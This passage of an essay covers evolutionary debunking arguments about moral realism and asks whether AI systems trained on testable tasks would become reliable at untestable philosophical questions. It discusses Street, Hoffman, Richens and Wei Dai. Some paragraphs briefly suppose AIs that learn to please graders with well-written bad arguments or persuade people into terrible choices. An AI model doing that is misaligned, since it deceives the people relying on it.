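Street thinks selection worked on urges more basic than the belief that one ought to return favours, such as the pull a chimpanzee may feel to help another that has groomed it. These urges then steered the judgments people later learned to put into words. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with those males. Street argues that if humans had evolved to feel as lions do, their considered moral views would probably have been different too.

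Sharon Street considers a realist who denies any relation between the evolutionary pressures on our values and the truth about what is valuable. She compares this realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. There are countless possible sets of values, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if pressures unrelated to the truth had led people to the correct one.

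The realist can say instead that selection tracked the truth, so people came to believe they should care for their children because this is true and knowing it was useful. Street explains the belief differently: parents who held it cared for their children, so more of their children survived. Her explanation is simpler, since it does not need independent truths about value, and it is clear at every step. It also covers more cases, such as people's deep tendency to favour their own group, which many now think is wrong. This tendency is puzzling if selection tracked the truth, but expected if selection favoured whatever led people to help relatives and those likely to return the help.

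We can't explain why it helped to believe that a lion was nearby without mentioning the lion, but we can explain why it helped to believe that one should feed one's children by mentioning only the feeding.

Some realists dispute this. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the tracking explanation are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a tenable answer to Street whether a particular claim about value is true or false, though the answer differs in each case. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had. This may save realism, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true, which a person who wants accurate moral beliefs needs to know.

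Street avoids scepticism by keeping the value judgments and giving up realism. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, doubts that this is the right lesson. If you learn that the man who told you about a new species of bird is a pathological liar, you stop believing what he said, but you don't conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think.

### A general ability to reason

The reply to Street that bears most on whether philosophical competence comes with general intelligence is that people can use reason to correct their errors. Selection gave humans a general ability to reason, and they can use it to discover truths that made no difference to survival, with astrophysics as the standard example.

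Several philosophers have defended versions of this reply. Street quotes Derek Parfit's suggestion that humans evolved to respond to reasons, much as cheetahs evolved to run fast. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit adds that a creature's beliefs can match truths that have no effect on it, just as a calculator reliably gives the right answers about numbers even though numbers don't affect its circuits. This answers the worry that moral truths would have to influence the brain in some mysterious way. But people who already knew arithmetic designed the calculator and tested its answers, and nothing has tested human moral judgment in that way.

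In *The Last Word* (1997) Thomas Nagel argues that nobody can step outside reason to judge it, since even an argument that evolution makes logic untrustworthy relies on logic. When you follow a proof, your reason for accepting the result is the proof, not a theory about how your brain evolved. Nagel thinks moral reasoning has similar authority. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he agrees with Street that moral realism conflicts with a purely Darwinian account of the mind, but he rejects that account as incomplete, because he is surer that pain is really bad than that the account is complete. His defence is strong for logic, which even the sceptic has to use, but weaker for ethics, because a person can give up the belief that pain is objectively bad and go on reasoning about everything else.

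William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, questions Street's claim about causes. Evolution explains why people can do mathematics, but the best explanation of why mathematicians believe a particular theorem is that they have a proof. Moral reflection may be autonomous in the same way, and some people may have turned against slavery because they saw what was wrong with it. FitzPatrick holds that biology alone cannot exclude this, so a debunker who insists that evolution explains our moral beliefs is assuming part of what the argument should prove. The complaint is fair, but it leaves open whether moral reflection has found any truths. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on this point, since moral philosophers have nothing that settles disputes as proofs do.

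The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason supported both egoism, on which each person should pursue their own good, and universal benevolence, on which one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". He could find no rational way to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution gives a reason to choose benevolence. Selection easily explains why people put themselves and their families first, but it would hardly favour a creature that cared about every stranger as much as about its own children. They conclude that people come to accept universal benevolence through reasoning, an ability that selection favoured for other purposes.

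The test case is not clear-cut. Evolution would lead people to favour relatives and friends rather than to be pure egoists, so it does not obviously debunk the egoism that Sidgwick found so hard to refute. Selection may also have indirectly encouraged people to talk about impartiality. If people evolved to justify themselves to each other, as Mercier and Sperber think, "this is fair to everyone" would have worked better than "this is good for me". Singer himself, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), described how such arguments could lead people to conclusions they had not meant to reach. This account is compatible with impartiality being true, but it makes it harder to say that only its truth could explain why people believe in it.

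### Where the premises come from

Street responds to any claim that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability by asking how that ability was related to moral truth. If it was unrelated, it would be a huge coincidence that it detects moral truths. If it was related, it must already have contained a simple ability to detect them, and the realist has to explain how that evolved. She thinks an ability to grasp moral truths, like the human eye, would be too specialised to have arisen by accident.

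The comparison with the eye is a good objection to a special moral sense but a weaker one to general reason. Humans can play chess without a specialised organ for it, because they can learn rules, imagine positions and compare outcomes. But a chess player gets the rules from other people and finds out who won. Street says the ability to do astrophysics extends simpler abilities to discover and model physical things, which were in contact with those things from the start. The realist needs to identify the corresponding starting point in ethics.

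Reason alone does not seem to establish that everyone's suffering is equally bad. Suppose you think your own suffering is bad. You notice that other people suffer too, and that you are not special from the point of view of the universe. You conclude that their suffering is just as bad as yours. The argument is valid if being you makes no difference to how bad suffering is, but an egoist can deny that. The egoist says that each person has reason to pursue their own good, which is consistent and applies the same rule to everyone. Sidgwick admitted that an egoist who made no claim about the universe's point of view could not be argued out of this position.

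The starting thought is also open to doubt. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To act on it, they need a further belief, such as that suffering is bad. If evolution explains any evaluative belief, it explains that one, since creatures that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. Kahane therefore argues that if de Lazari-Radek and Singer take an evolutionary origin as enough to debunk partiality, they must also reject the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence can then no longer guide action. If that belief can be defended despite its origin, partiality may be defensible too.

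The realist's best reply is that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it. Evolution explains why a burn hurts, but anyone who is burned can tell directly that the pain is bad. Street replies that this depends on what pain is. After surgery or drugs, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why it is bad for them. If it counts as pain only when they mind it, its badness depends on their attitude, as Street claims. Realists can accept that pain has to feel unpleasant to be bad, but they deny that its badness depends on anyone's beliefs or considered judgments. This position seems reasonable, and it makes the badness of pain the best candidate for a moral premise that does not just reflect an evolved bias. But people cannot learn from feeling pain whether it is permissible to hurt one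 person to spare five.

Street's claim about reflection is somewhat stronger than she needs. She says people can test evaluative judgments only against other evaluative judgments and the facts, so if most of the judgments they started with were wrong, they are cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Logic and factual knowledge are not contaminated in this way. People can use them to find a contradiction, or to show that a prejudice against some group depends on a falsehood about its members, but not to decide which of two contradictory values to give up. Street later extends this point with examples of coherent eccentrics, whose values are bizarre but do not contradict one another.

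An AI would need premises too. Training would take the place of natural selection. If developers rewarded a system only for correct proofs and working programs, it could become very good at drawing conclusions without learning from those rewards that pain matters.

### Is mathematics any better off?

Many debunkers exempt mathematics. Richard Joyce argues that nobody can explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped survival without assuming that the belief is true. If there is one lion to its left and one to its right, a creature that thinks 1 + 1 = 0 leaves its hiding place and gets eaten, apparently because there really are two lions.

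Clarke-Doane replies that this explanation needs a fact about lions but no fact about numbers. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions. Logicians can state this using only words such as "some", "all", "not" and "the same as". The equation 1 + 1 = 2 is about numbers themselves, which on a realist view exist independently of minds. The creature that believes the equation would survive whether or not numbers existed. Critics object that a fact about lions explains only how the belief helped with lions, and that a general explanation needs a more powerful logic, which may be as mysterious as arithmetic. Clarke-Doane suggests other ways to generalise, but treats the objection as a real difficulty. *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) defends at greater length the conclusion that evolution threatens realism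 about mathematics as much as realism about morality.

This challenges anyone who uses evolution to dismiss ethics while trusting mathematics. But arithmetic would still give correct answers about lions, money and bridges even if numbers didn't exist independently of us. Without an independent moral truth, what remains of "I should feed my child" is the fact that feeding children keeps them alive. So the need to survive can explain why we are good at using mathematics, even if it can't explain the belief that numbers exist.

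Clarke-Doane also asks how learning about a belief's origin could undermine it. It might show that the belief is not sensitive, meaning that people would have held it even if it had been false. But most philosophers think that basic moral truths, like mathematical ones, could not have been false. Or it might show that the belief is not safe, meaning that people could easily have ended up with a false one. Yet if evolution was bound to give people the moral beliefs they have, and those beliefs are true and could not have been false, people could not easily have gone wrong. Clarke-Doane notes the irony that a good evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs may help the realist.

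The defence has two weak points. It shows that basic moral beliefs are safe if they are true, but the original question was whether they are true. It also depends on the claim that evolution could not easily have produced different moral beliefs. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If intelligent creatures could easily have evolved with such values, then either they or we would have false moral beliefs, and each species' evolved beliefs would be much less safe.

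### From logic to metaphysics

Plantinga's question about whether human minds are reliable is too broad. *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, by Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober, supports taking subjects one at a time, since a mind can be reliable on some and unreliable on others. The link between survival and truth is strongest in logic. An animal that knows a predator is behind one of two rocks, and sees that it is not behind the left one, needs to conclude that it is behind the right one. People still make many mistakes in abstract logic, as the card task showed. The link is weaker for disputes about which logic is correct, such as whether a sentence can be both true and false, because the rival logics give the same answer about the predator.

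Evolution directly explains some of people's skill with small numbers. Support for trusting human reasoning in the rest of mathematics is indirect. People can check a proof step by step, and scientists and engineers find out when a calculation is wrong. These checks give good grounds for trusting claims about what follows from a set of axioms, but weaker grounds for trusting axioms about infinite collections so large that no measurement could ever involve them.

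The link between survival and sound reasoning about decisions is strong where the competing decision theories agree, as they do on most ordinary choices, because creatures that chose badly went hungry. The theories disagree in cases like Newcomb's problem. Other people were predictors of a sort in ancestral life. Someone whom others could rely on to keep a promise, even when breaking it would be advantageous, probably attracted more partners, so selection may have favoured a disposition that resembles taking one box. That would not show that one-boxers are right, because Lewis could again reply that the world had rewarded irrationality.

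In ethics, the link holds for the facts that moral arguments use, such as what hurts people, what they want and what they will probably do. It is missing, or at best limited to simple cases like one's own pain, for principles about how to act on those facts. Some realists try to supply the link by identifying goodness with a natural property that people could have evolved to notice, such as whatever makes creatures flourish. Street answers that realists would still have to use their evolved values to work out which natural property is the right one.

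The case for trusting evolved reason is mixed in metaphysics. Belief in lasting objects, causes and other minds helped people survive, and it is hard to explain why without supposing that the world contains something like them. But most rival metaphysical theories differ only on things a hunter could not notice. Someone who thinks the past and future are as real as the present would duck a spear just as quickly as someone who thinks only the present exists. Clarke-Doane similarly argues that if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair did not make up a further object, the chair, we would still believe that they did, and the belief would be just as useful.

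## Does success on testable problems carry over to untestable ones?

Natural selection acts on what animals do, and developers train an AI by scoring what it does, including what it writes. A belief affects the score only if it changes behaviour. Two systems could therefore do equally well in training and still disagree about philosophy.

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 AIs on 10,000 tasks, such as forecasting storms, designing bridges and trading shares. At the start, 700 are presentists, which believe that only the present exists, and 300 are eternalists, which believe that the past and future are just as real. Both types make the same predictions and choices on every task, so they always get the same score. The developer keeps copying the highest scorers, breaking ties at random. Chance will eventually eliminate one type, and the probability that the presentists survive is 70 percent,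 the same as their initial share. Making the tasks harder or adding a million more would not change that probability.

A real AI doesn't start training with a view about time. If it develops one, the cause will be something other than its score on these tasks, such as which ideas are easiest for it to learn.

The same problem can arise with beliefs that do affect action. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree on ordinary choices, so if the training contains only those, an AI of each kind will get the same score. The two will choose differently only when they face Newcomb's problem. The developer could add it to the training, but would first have to decide which choice to reward.

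### When accurate perception pays

Training and selection shape beliefs more strongly when those beliefs affect performance. Even for those beliefs, researchers disagree about whether the best performers see the world accurately.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that perceptions shaped by natural selection mostly do not show the world as it is. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash et al., 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, describes an imaginary creature called a kritre that eats something called stuph and sees only two shades of grey. If more stuph is always better, kritres do best when they see light grey for large amounts and dark grey for small ones. Their perception is then accurate in the sense that it preserves the order of the amounts. But if a medium amount is best, and too much is as bad as too little, the most successful kritres see light grey for medium amounts and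 dark grey for both extremes. They eat well, but they can't tell too much stuph from too little. Oxygen is a real example of something that harms people in both very small and very large amounts.

Prakash and colleagues then prove that order-preserving payoffs are rare. A payoff function assigns each possible state of the world a value for the creature. As the number of states and payoffs grows, the fraction of payoff functions that preserve the order of the states shrinks to zero. With 11 amounts of food and 11 levels of payoff, for example, only 352,716 of about 285 billion payoff functions never fall as the amount of food rises.

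This count treats all payoff functions as equally likely, and most of the 285 billion are highly irregular. Under a typical one, three berries might nourish an animal, four might kill it and five might nourish it again. In nature, similar amounts usually have similar effects. But the kritre's payoffs rise and fall smoothly and still mislead it, so Hoffman's argument doesn't depend entirely on the count.

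*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), also from Hoffman's group, contains the better-known theorem. It compares a creature that works out the most probable state of the world and acts on that with a creature that chooses the highest expected payoff. The second creature does consistently better. For example, a mushroom might have a 60 percent chance of being edible, which would gain the creature 10 points, and a 40 percent chance of being poisonous, which would lose it 100. The truth-seeker eats the mushroom because it is probably edible, and averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 points, while the payoff-seeker leaves it alone.

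The truth-seeker loses here because it ignores a 40 percent chance of poison, so it is a poor model of caring about the truth. The payoff-seeker's calculation uses accurate probabilities. Hoffman can reply that the payoff-seeker need not do the calculation, because selection could give it an aversion to mushrooms of that colour without it ever representing poison. That would work as long as eating mushrooms was the only thing the creature ever wanted to do with them.

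Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, show how perception that serves one goal can fail a creature that has several. Their example is an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. A frog that saw pools simply as good or bad for eggs would lay them in the right places. But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it will go hungry, because fresh water and very salty water look the same to it.

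They tested the idea with simulated evolution. Each creature saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as one of two colours, and its perception counted as accurate if all the amounts it saw in one colour were larger than all those it saw in the other. Populations of 1,000 creatures evolved for 1,500 generations, and they repeated this 1,000 times for each number of tasks. With one task, accurate perception won in only 8 percent of the runs. With five tasks it won in 12 percent, with 200 in more than half, and with 2,000 in 97 percent. The variety of tasks mattered too, since accurate perception won every time with just two tasks that rewarded very different amounts.

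The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If the frog could see pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry, it could get by with two sets of misleading appearances. Berke and colleagues think human perception does stay the same, since people still see the two lines in a visual illusion as unequal after measuring them. This assumption may be less safe for AIs, because a neural network can represent the same thing differently depending on its instructions.

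Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* gives a mathematical account that covers both sides. It compares any two states of the world by squaring the difference between their payoffs on each task and averaging the squares over all the tasks. If two states have the same payoff on 99 tasks out of 100 and differ by 10 points on the other, the average is 10² / 100 = 1. A mind that cannot tell the two states apart loses something if the average is above zero, and nothing if it is zero. This is true whether natural selection or a training algorithm shaped the mind, provided that it perceives things the same way for every task. If a mind has too few perceptions to make every distinction that matters, it does best to keep the ones whose loss would do the most harm.

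Some mistakes reduce fitness so little that selection barely removes them. In Dalla Riva's simulations, errors reduced fitness by about the same amount across populations, even though the share of fully accurate perceivers ranged from 0 to 63 percent. Good overall performance is therefore weak evidence that a mind is right about things that seldom affect its performance.

### What a general agent has to know

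Perception is very different from theorizing about the world, but a similar result holds for planning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an AI cannot become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and never acts at random. It receives goals of up to *n* sub-goals, and for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

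The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30 percent of the time. It is told to press the button 100 times and make the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot will bet on more than 10 if *k* is 10, and on at most 50 if *k* is 50. As *k* rises, the robot switches bets at about 30, so someone who has seen only its choices can work out that the door opens about 30 percent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model.

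If *p* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For an event with a probability of 50 percent and an agent that does at least 90 percent as well as possible (δ = 0.1), the estimate is within about 10.5 percentage points of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals (*n* = 51), and within about 1 point if it can handle 5,001. So agents that can carry out longer plans must contain more accurate models. This does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract even a partial model from one.

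*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The extended proof covers agents that sometimes act at random, if they do more than half as well as possible, and worlds the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

Richens and colleagues suggest that a world model learned this way could support many other abilities, including, with further assumptions, causal reasoning and imagining how things might have gone differently. This would favor the by-product answer, since the goals in the proof are simple ones that an agent could pursue alone, without the need to persuade others that Mercier and Sperber think our ancestors faced.

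But the model contains only what the agent needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In the setting Richens and colleagues use, an agent can succeed at every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. The model can also omit very rare events. They add that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

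These results apply only to beliefs that affect action. Berke and colleagues' frogs become accurate because mistakes make them choose the wrong pool, and Richens and colleagues extract the robot's model from its choices. Their method would extract the same model from the presentist and the eternalist, because the two make all the same choices. An AI that designs bridges must know how steel bends, but it doesn't need to know whether the past exists, because steel bends the same way in either case.

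### Habits that might carry over

A mind does not acquire each of its beliefs separately, so training might still affect untestable beliefs indirectly. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a mind that is accurate about many subjects may have learned ways of reasoning that also work in philosophy.

Training on prediction encourages a preference for simple explanations. If ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, an AI that draws the line will usually predict the eleventh better than one that draws a wiggly curve through all ten. The same preference counts against the idea that the universe began five minutes ago, which would make every fossil and memory a separate coincidence. It helps less with the dispute over whether only the present exists. The presentist can claim to believe in fewer things, and the eternalist can claim to do without a special moment called "now". In physics, predictions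 can show which kind of simplicity is worth having, but in this dispute there are no predictions to compare.

AIs might also carry calibration over to untestable problems, which means being as confident as their record justifies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 70 percent chance each, about 70 of them happen. An AI with this habit would presumably notice that brilliant people disagree about free will and avoid being certain about it. Such caution could prevent a disaster if the AI were about to act on a controversial moral theory, although it wouldn't reveal which theory was correct.

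The ability to spot bad arguments should carry over best, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on the subject. In an old joke, nothing is better than happiness, and a sandwich is better than nothing, so a sandwich is better than happiness. An AI that had learned to notice shifts of meaning in contracts would see that "nothing" changes meaning halfway through, and it could find the same fault in arguments where it is much harder to see. But people can still disagree after all the bad arguments have been rejected, as seems to have happened with Newcomb's problem.

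Training might not produce these habits in a general form. An AI that reasoned carefully only when somebody could check the answer would score just as well as one that always did. In most cases the general habit is probably easier to learn, since the selective one requires the AI to recognise which questions people can check. But this reason becomes weaker as the difference between checkable and uncheckable questions becomes more obvious.

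Cotton-Barratt's case for expecting weak philosophical competence applies here, because developers could use practice questions to select for these habits. For instance, they might give an AI only what scientists knew in 1890 and ask whether atoms are real or just a convenient fiction. Eminent scientists disagreed about that then, and experiments settled it within about 20 years. An AI that did well on hundreds of questions like this would deserve some trust on similar questions that are still open today. Cotton-Barratt has some hope that strong competence would develop from weak competence, but worries that it won't.

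### Choosing a philosopher by its test scores

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, has proposed a more systematic way to use testable questions. According to Bentham's Bulldog, developers would train many superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in whether they favour intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and in how far they favour simple theories over theories that fit the data more closely. The developers would test all the AIs on subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put their philosophical questions to the AI with the best record.

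How well this works depends on how closely success on the tests goes with accuracy in philosophy. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates whose test scores follow a bell curve. On average, the best of them will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely scores are typically spread). If accuracy on untestable questions also follows a bell curve and rises in proportion to test scores, the winner's expected advantage there is 3.2 times the correlation between the two:

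| Correlation between test scores and accuracy on untestable questions | Winner's expected advantage on untestable questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 0.3 | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 0.6 | 1.9 standard deviations |

Even a correlation of 0.3 would make the plan worthwhile, because the winner would have about an 84 percent chance of being better at philosophy than the average candidate. Adding candidates helps surprisingly little. The best of a million would score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the testable problems, but this would raise the expected advantage in philosophy only from 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations. Doubling the correlation would double the expected advantage.

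A simple model shows where a correlation of 0.3 might come from. Each constitution has many independent settings, of which ten matter equally for the tests and ten matter equally for philosophy. If three settings are on both lists, and the same choice helps with both, the correlation is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. The preference for simplicity might be one of the three. The weight given to moral intuitions probably isn't, since it doesn't affect a weather forecast. Test scores would then leave that setting to chance, as they did with the two AIs' beliefs about time.

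Success on testable problems could even be negatively correlated with success on untestable ones. An AI whose constitution required it to dismiss any question it could not test might do very well on the tests, because it would spend no effort on anything else, but it would be a poor guide to ethics.

Nobody can directly measure the correlation between success on testable and untestable questions without grading answers to the untestable ones. As a substitute, developers could select the AIs that are best at mathematics and check whether they also forecast better than the others. If skill carried over between such different subjects, it would be more plausible that it carried over to philosophy. But people can check the answers in both mathematics and forecasting, and skill may carry over between them for that reason, which would not apply to philosophy.

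Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan but accepts that it might fail. Science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training would improve the intuitions too. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably would not. Someone who cares no more about saving 200,000 birds than 2,000 is probably making a mistake. An AI with a better grasp of numbers could avoid that mistake, but it would still have to decide how much a bird's life matters compared with a person's.

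The table also leaves out how good the average candidate is. If all 1,000 AIs picked up the same false belief from the same human books, the winner would hold it too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several top-scoring AIs. This would reduce the danger that one AI's peculiar rule determines the result, but would not remove an error they all share.

### How AI training differs from evolution

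Evolution never rewarded our ancestors for thinking about the nature of time. AI training comes closer to doing so, because developers usually begin by training a system to predict human writing, some of which is philosophy. To predict the next paragraph of an article defending presentism, an AI needs some grasp of the arguments, which gives it a much better start than our ancestors had. However, this training rewards it for predicting what presentists and eternalists would write, and it can do that without being right about which view is correct.

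Developers can also aim at philosophical skill directly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if humans became fairly good at philosophy when nothing was selecting for it, AIs should become better still when people are trying to make them good at it. One way to try is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would grade the first AIs and help to improve them until they were somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Plenty of people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write anything as good.

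People do seem able to recognise skill beyond their own, but skilled philosophers can still be wrong. A two-boxer can admire the work of the best one-boxers and still think they are wrong about Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, so a series of improvements in philosophical skill could lead to different views depending on who made them. Training an AI on graders' rewards adds a danger that was not present in the same form in evolution. The AI learns to produce whatever the graders approve of, and they will sometimes approve of a bad argument because it is well written. AIs trained this way might then pass the same weakness on to the next generation.

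Humans may still have one advantage if some philosophical questions can't be answered without feeling pain or seeing colours. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people should then build conscious AIs to answer them. But people would need to know which AIs were conscious, which is itself a very hard philosophical question, partly because an AI that had learned from human writing could describe a headache convincingly whether or not it had ever felt anything.

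### Wei Dai's comparison with drawing hands

Wei Dai fears that AIs could stay bad at philosophy while they become excellent at other things. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with a famous weakness of that period's image generators, which could produce beautiful landscapes but drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai suggested that hands may have been difficult because they can take up a huge number of positions and a photograph shows only part of a hand. Dai also suggested that most hands in the training images were tiny, and that there were too few of them for the AI to devote much of its capacity to getting them right.

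Philosophy has some of the same disadvantages. Good examples are scarce and make up a small part of the training data, and a lot of unhelpful writing is also called philosophy. But the problem with hands was never going to last long, because people understand how hands work, they can take more photographs, and anyone can see when a picture is wrong. Dai pointed out that none of these remedies are available in philosophy.

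Some commenters doubted that hands were especially hard for image generators. One suggested that the landscapes were just as bad, but that people notice mistakes in hands more easily. Another replied that faces had been an early success because nearly every face has the same features in the same places, whereas almost nothing about a hand is predictable. If the first commenter was right, people should be more worried about philosophy, because a philosophical mistake may be more like impossible shadows on a hillside, which most viewers would never notice, than like a sixth finger.

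In a longer reply, a commenter asked why AIs would not learn philosophy by default from the existing literature and human feedback. The commenter expected people to notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter also argued that bad economic policy might look good just as bad philosophy might, so researchers worried about this should work on the general problem of rewarding AIs accurately.

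Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. They might not recover if they used new technology to make their present values permanent, or if AIs trained to be persuasive talked them into something terrible with bad philosophical arguments. The comparison with mathematics is also weak, since mathematicians can check a proof. The commenter has a stronger point about the general problem, because a method that made AIs report their beliefs honestly would help in both economics and philosophy. Economists could then compare an AI's honest predictions with what happened. People would learn what the AI believed from an honest report about free will, but they would still have to work out whether to believe it too.

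Another commenter thought that developers could always have picked out good pictures of hands, but that there are no clear examples of good philosophy to train on. Dai was unsure whether good examples exist but are hard to find, or whether people understand philosophy too poorly to say what a good example would be. The difference matters because, if the examples exist, philosophers could collect them, and the problem would become more like the one with hands.

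Dai later noted that AI-generated hands had become much better, as one would expect, since anyone can see the mistakes. But when Dai showed leading AI models a picture with eight fingers, three counted ten and another counted twelve. Drawing a convincing hand and counting the fingers in a picture turned out to be separate skills, and the same may be true of writing a convincing argument and judging whether it works.

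## Is philosophy a different kind of inquiry from science and mathematics?

An AI that masters physics and mathematics will have learned how physicists and mathematicians work. If philosophers work in much the same way, it will also have learned most of what it needs for philosophy. Otherwise, it could be brilliant at science but poor at philosophy. Wei Dai thinks the methods differ enough to make this a serious danger, while the Oxford logician Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is just another science.

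### Methods that people can write down

Dai's main evidence is that people understand the methods of science and mathematics much better than those of philosophy. Formal logic and set theory define a proof so exactly that a computer can check one. Science has Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Dai calls both accounts very far from perfect but says philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

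Solomonoff induction treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a series of observations. A program *L* bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. You then discard every program whose output contradicts what you have observed, and average the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

Suppose a lamp has alternated between on and off each second for 20 seconds, starting with on. One program, 10 bits long, prints "on, off" forever. Another, 25 bits long, does the same for 20 seconds and then prints "off" forever. Both fit the observations so far, but the first is 15 bits shorter, so it has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight. With only these two hypotheses, the probability that the lamp comes on next is 32,768/32,769, or about 99.997 percent. If it stays off, you discard the first program and the second gets all the weight.

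The full method uses every possible program. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever print anything. But it gives a mathematical form to the advice to prefer simple theories that fit the data. Solomonoff also proved that if some program could generate the data, the method's total error has a limit that depends on that program's length.

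Solomonoff induction helps much less with untestable questions than with testable ones. A presentist's program and an eternalist's program could output the same observations, in which case no observation would ever change their relative weights. The shorter program gets more weight, but which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. So even the best formal account of science requires somebody to choose a starting point.

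Dai thinks an explicit understanding of a subject helps people make progress in it and train AIs to do it. Dai would therefore find it suspicious if the AI methods that work for science and mathematics worked equally well for philosophy, where we lack that understanding. But people were good at science and mathematics long before they had formal accounts of them. Newton worked centuries before Solomonoff induction was invented, and today's AIs learn mostly from examples. Formal logic's biggest practical benefit to AI is that it lets computers check proofs, and nobody has a comparable way to check philosophy.

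### An agent that cannot question its prior

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai describes an agent that uses Solomonoff's weights as its prior and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, judged by its own goals. Such an agent could be extremely intelligent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised example, gets the highest possible score on the measure of general intelligence he and Shane Legg devised. Yet Dai says such an agent could never realise that its prior was wrong.

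One reason to doubt the prior is that it gives no weight to anything a program could not produce. An example is a box that correctly tells you whether any program you type in will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a box gave a million correct answers, people would start to wonder whether it really could do it, but Dai's agent would not, because it gave that hypothesis zero weight at the start and no evidence can raise it. The agent would keep switching to longer programs that reproduced the answers so far.

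The agent would not agree to replace its prior either. If someone offered it a new prior that gave the two lamp programs equal weight, it would judge the offer by its current prior. It would therefore be almost certain that the lamp will come on, and would expect to make bad bets with the new prior. Any other prior would look no better to it than its own, and usually worse.

Dai's intuition is that the agent's failure to see the mistake is a defect in the agent and does not make the mistake a matter of opinion, but he asks how anyone could tell. He adds that the agent would not try to answer questions about what is rational or moral, and that no human answer would persuade it.

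The example shows that an agent can be extremely good at achieving its goals and still be unable to do some philosophy. It is weaker evidence about AIs that people might build, because this agent's limitation comes from a prior that its designer fixed in advance. Nobody writes a prior into a language model in this way. A language model learns from human writing, including Dai's criticism of the universal prior, and can explain that criticism.

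But an AI can explain a criticism without acting on it. Even Dai's agent could learn to predict what Dai would write and, if rewarded for doing so, could produce an excellent essay on the faults of its own prior while continuing to use that prior. A language model's design and training also give it tendencies that work like a prior and that it cannot fully inspect, and people have such tendencies too. The realistic danger is an AI that can state a good objection to its own way of thinking but doesn't change its mind, which is close to Carlsmith's worry about disposition.

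### Slow, general-purpose problem solving

Dai gave a fuller account in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), describing philosophy as the way people deal with questions for which they have no established method. AIs often go wrong when a situation is unlike their training, because they apply what they learned anyway. People can sometimes notice that a question, such as whether insects matter morally, is strange, and feel confused instead of answering confidently.

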